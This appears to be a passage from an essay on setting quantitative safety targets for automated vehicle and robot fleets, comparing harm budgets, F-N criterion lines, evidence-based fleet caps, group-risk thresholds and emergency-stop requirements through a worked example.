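In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) propose a more detailed system of budgets for automated cars. They sort harm into classes, from frightening a pedestrian to killing one, and give each class a maximum frequency. Every type of incident uses up part of the budget for one or more classes. For example, if 70% of low-speed collisions with pedestrians cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones, the developer divides the collision frequency between the two classes in that proportion.

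These classes depend on how badly an incident hurts someone, not on how many people it hurts. A regulator could add a class for accidents with ten or more deaths. Software mistakes, worn parts and weak sensors all count against the same budgets, so a developer gains nothing by blaming one cause instead of another. But a company could evade a budget that covered only common-mode failure by describing a shared fault as a series of local ones.

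Even an honest estimate leaves out how many people die in each accident. A shock that kills 4 people once every 100 years uses as much of the budget as one that kills 400 once every 10,000 years.

### A line for each software version

A criterion line takes account of the size of an accident. No regulator appears to have published one for automated vehicles, and there may be none for robots either. One could apply the extended British line, F = 0.01/N, to every software version and leave accidents with fewer than ten deaths to the rate target. The trigger rule, with a 24-hour window, would determine which deaths count as one event.

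Fleet A would pass and Fleet B would fail, at four times the limit for N = 40. The fleet whose shock kills 400 people once every 10,000 years would also fail, at four times the limit for N = 400. The line does not cover the fleet whose shock kills only four people.

Koopman and Widen give a good reason to want such a limit. They warn that one defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before anyone could reverse it, and that forecasts based on independent failures would then be wrong. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), they add that ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, does not explicitly require adding up a vehicle's risks or examining how they are related. They also mention robotaxis that lost their connection and stopped because a concert elsewhere had overloaded the mobile network.

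Such a line would still have the inconsistencies that Evans and Verlander described, and a developer could weaken it by dividing a fleet into many versions. Its constant, 0.01, comes from the judgement about Canvey Island, which is hard to apply to robots.

### A cap that rises with evidence

If nobody knows whether a policy has a serious flaw, a regulator can limit how many robots run it. As a precedent, Koopman (2024) notes that in August 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the robotaxi company Cruise to halve its active fleet after a crash with a fire truck caused an injury.

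A cap can also start low and rise. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked out how quickly a fleet can grow in this way. They calculated how much longer the vehicles could operate before the chance of an accident exceeded a chosen level, such as 5%, rather than trying to prove that the accident rate is extremely low.

The assessor has to supply only one number, her initial confidence that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. Suppose it is 92%. If a fault does exist, nobody knows how often it would cause an accident, so the calculation uses the most pessimistic possibility. A very dangerous fault would probably have caused an accident already, and a very mild one would probably go on causing none. The worst case lies between them and can be worked out as follows:

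1. The most worrying fault had about a 70% chance of causing no accident so far.
2. After the accident-free record, the probability that this fault exists falls from 8% to 5.7%.
3. Over five times as much future operation, the fault would have a 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% chance of causing an accident.
4. The overall chance of an accident is therefore 0.057 × 0.83, or just under 5%.

Each accident-free month therefore supports another five months of operation, provided that the number of vehicles stays the same. A growing fleet covers the same extra distance sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the total distance they have driven increases with the square of time. The fleet then reaches six times its current total (the distance already driven plus five times as much) in √6, or about 2.45, times the time elapsed so far. One accident-free year therefore supports only about 1.45 more years.

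In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles run for 24 months, and then a factory adds ten a month. The period for which the assessor can be 95% confident of no accidents drops to 10 months. If the factory instead adds three a month for the first year, the period never falls below about 15 months.

A robot company could follow the same reasoning. If 100 robots work for a year without killing anyone, the record supports 500 robots in the second year. The 600 robot-years completed by the end of that year support 3,000 robots in the third, and the 3,600 completed a year later would support 18,000 in the fourth, more than the company needs. Fleet A has an 87% chance of getting through the first three years without a death, and Fleet B has about an 88% chance because its single deaths are slightly rarer. These chances are so close that the cap does not distinguish between the fleets.

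The method depends on the strong assumptions that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, that accidents on different trips are independent, and that none has happened yet. Bishop and colleagues think it is suitable throughout the lives of simple vehicles in controlled places, such as a mine. For cars on public roads, they recommend it only for the early period.

A single accident would remove all the confidence the method provides, even though a good fleet will eventually have one. At Fleet A's rate, there is about a 10% chance of a death in the first ten million robot-hours, which 2,500 robots complete in a year. A death from about the third year onward would therefore not show that the policy was worse than expected. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses records that contain failures and finds that confidence can still approach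 certainty after enough further operation.

Updates cause a similar problem. A company that changes its robots' policy every month can keep counting the earlier record only if it can show that the changes did not make the robots more dangerous. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* lists later methods that let an assessor use evidence from before a change when there is little data from after it.

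Assuming independence is the most serious problem for a fleet like B, because adding robots provides no extra evidence about a shock that hits them all. By the fourth year, Fleet B could have 10,000 robots and still have almost no evidence about its shock.

A cap is still useful against such a shock because it limits the death toll. With 2,500 robots, Fleet B's shock would kill ten people, which puts it exactly on the extended British line. A regulator could hold the fleet at that size until the developer had demonstrated another protection, such as a way to stop every robot quickly.

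### Harm that falls on one group

None of these five targets takes account of who dies. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that automated cars reduce American road deaths from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He expects the public to reject this outcome despite the lives saved, and thinks it would have good reason to. He calls such patterns "risk hot spots" and is especially concerned about those that affect vulnerable groups.

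There is some evidence of such a pattern in San Francisco, where the fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis. Koopman and Widen point out that 11 of them happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The Tenderloin is also one of the busiest districts for emergency calls, so these figures do not show that the cars behaved worse there than elsewhere.

Koopman proposes requiring an automated car to meet several separate thresholds, so that a good score on one cannot make up for a bad score on another. The car should be at least as safe as human drivers on average, should not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group, and should not drive in ways for which a person would lose their licence.

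Such thresholds can lead to more deaths. Rejecting the cars in his example would mean 30,000 more deaths a year if the only alternative were human drivers. Koopman accepts that meeting the other thresholds may save fewer lives at first. His argument is more persuasive when the developer can remove the pattern at a reasonable cost, and a company could very likely teach its cars to stop at red lights.

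A regulator who worries about both hot spots and common shocks needs a separate limit for each, because they are different problems. The 10,000 children would die in 10,000 separate accidents, so an F-N curve would show nothing unusual beyond N = 1. Fleet B's 40 victims could be a cross-section of the whole population, in which case a limit on the risk to each group would not reveal the shock.

### A combined target for Fleet B

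The weaknesses of the five forms are different enough that combining some of them makes sense. A simple combination for one software version might have three parts:

- **Rate:** at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per robot-hour from all causes, which is 0.8 a year for 10,000 robots.
- **Line:** F no higher than 0.01/N for events with ten or more deaths, counting all deaths from one trigger within 24 hours.
- **Time to stop:** every robot in a safe state within 30 minutes of the first death.

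Fleet B meets the rate but fails the other two parts of the target. The table shows what several changes would achieve, assuming, as before, that the shock kills ten people per hour for four hours unless someone stops the robots.

| Change | Expected deaths per year (limit 0.8) | Highest multiple of the line's limit | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 4 | Fails |
| Half as many single deaths | 0.22 | 4 | Fails |
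| Trials that catch 80% of the faults behind shocks | 0.37 | 0.8 | Fails |
| Five unrelated versions with 2,000 robots each | 0.40 | No event with ten deaths | Fails |
| Stopping the fleet 30 minutes after the first death | 0.37 | 0.07 | Passes |

Only the fast stop meets all three parts. It reduces the average toll of a shock to six deaths, counting the first and about five more in the following half-hour. About 7% of shocks would still kill ten or more people. Such accidents would happen about 7 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, well below the limit of 10⁻³.

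The choice of line matters less than one might expect. With a 30-minute stop, Fleet B would exceed the former Dutch line by a factor of seven at N = 10. If the deaths came at a steady pace, the company could meet that line too by stopping the robots in 20 minutes. If all 40 people died in the first minute, the company would need better trials or a safety layer to meet it.

Halving single deaths would save the most lives, 0.18 a year compared with 0.034 for the fast stop, but it would not help Fleet B pass. If every sudden stop caused 0.02 deaths, as in the earlier example, two false alarms a year would cancel the benefit of the fast stop, and Fleet B would still pass. A regulator should therefore count deaths from false alarms and not treat passing the target as proof that the company has chosen the best safety measures.

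### Frequencies that nobody can demonstrate

A developer cannot show by testing that a shock comes only once in 1,000 years, so a limit that depends on this frequency may seem to invite invented numbers. Strigini (2021), in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, rejects a common reaction to such difficulties, which is to forget about probabilities and just invest in good design and testing. One reason to agree with him is that people who decide to release a policy accept some level of risk whether or not they write it down.

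The objection is still right that regulators should not treat an estimate of one shock in 1,000 years as a measurement. They can rely on it less by favouring measures that work across a wide range of frequencies. If trials make Fleet B's shock rarer but each shock still kills 40 people, the fleet only narrowly passes the line, and a 25% error in the frequency could make it fail. With a 30-minute stop, the fleet would still pass if shocks came once in 68 years, about 15 times as often as assumed.

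A developer can also show how quickly it can stop its robots. It could hold drills at night, when few people are nearby, and measure how long the slowest robot takes to stop. These drills would not measure how quickly staff recognise a real shock, so the regulator might also want tests in which staff receive simulated accident reports without warning.

According to Bishop and colleagues, Britain's nuclear regulator similarly asks for both proof that developers followed good practice and independent checks, including statistical testing. This usually works because the plant has other layers of defence, so no single system has to meet an extreme target. A robot policy with a reliable way to stop it would likewise need less proof than one without.

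### Lives lost through delay

If robots are safer than what they replace, a strict target can lead to more deaths by keeping them out of use. Koopman and Widen trace one version of this argument to a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves, which popularised the idea that automated cars should go on the road once they are 10% safer than human drivers. Junietz and colleagues make a similar point about aircraft. Each new generation of airliners initially had a higher rate of fatal accidents than the planes already flying, but within five to ten years it had the lowest rate. Stricter approval might have delayed that improvement.

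Suppose the work that Fleet B does would otherwise kill 0.8 people a year. Using the robots saves 0.4 lives a year, and adding the fast stop saves another 0.034. Over ten years, the stop saves 0.34 lives, about as many as would be lost by delaying the robots for ten months. If every death counts equally, it is therefore worth delaying the robots by up to about ten months to develop the stop.

This result depends heavily on how often the shock occurs. If it occurs once in 100 years, Fleet B without the stop kills 0.76 people a year, hardly better than what it replaces. A year's delay then causes only 0.04 additional deaths, and the stop makes up for that in less than two months. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when the shock is common, but nobody knows in advance how common it is.

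The rising cap could also lead to deaths, because it would allow only 3,600 robot-years of work in its first three years instead of 30,000. If the robots are as safe as the company hopes, the missing work would have saved about one life. Suppose there is also an 8% chance that the policy has a serious flaw. The cap would then save lives on average only if the flaw would cause at least about 12 more deaths when all 10,000 robots are released at once than when they are released gradually. Whether it would depends mainly on how quickly the company noticed the flaw and stopped the robots, so a company that can stop them quickly has less need of a cap.

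The argument about delay also assumes that the robots are safer. Koopman writes that no company yet has enough driving data to draw a credible conclusion about deaths, although data on less serious crashes accumulate much faster. Koopman and Widen add that a company that accepts extra risk now to make its cars safer later is asking today's road users to bear a danger for the benefit of future ones, and that the promised improvement may not arrive. But Koopman sees no reason for regulators to hold back a car that meets every threshold just because it could be safer.
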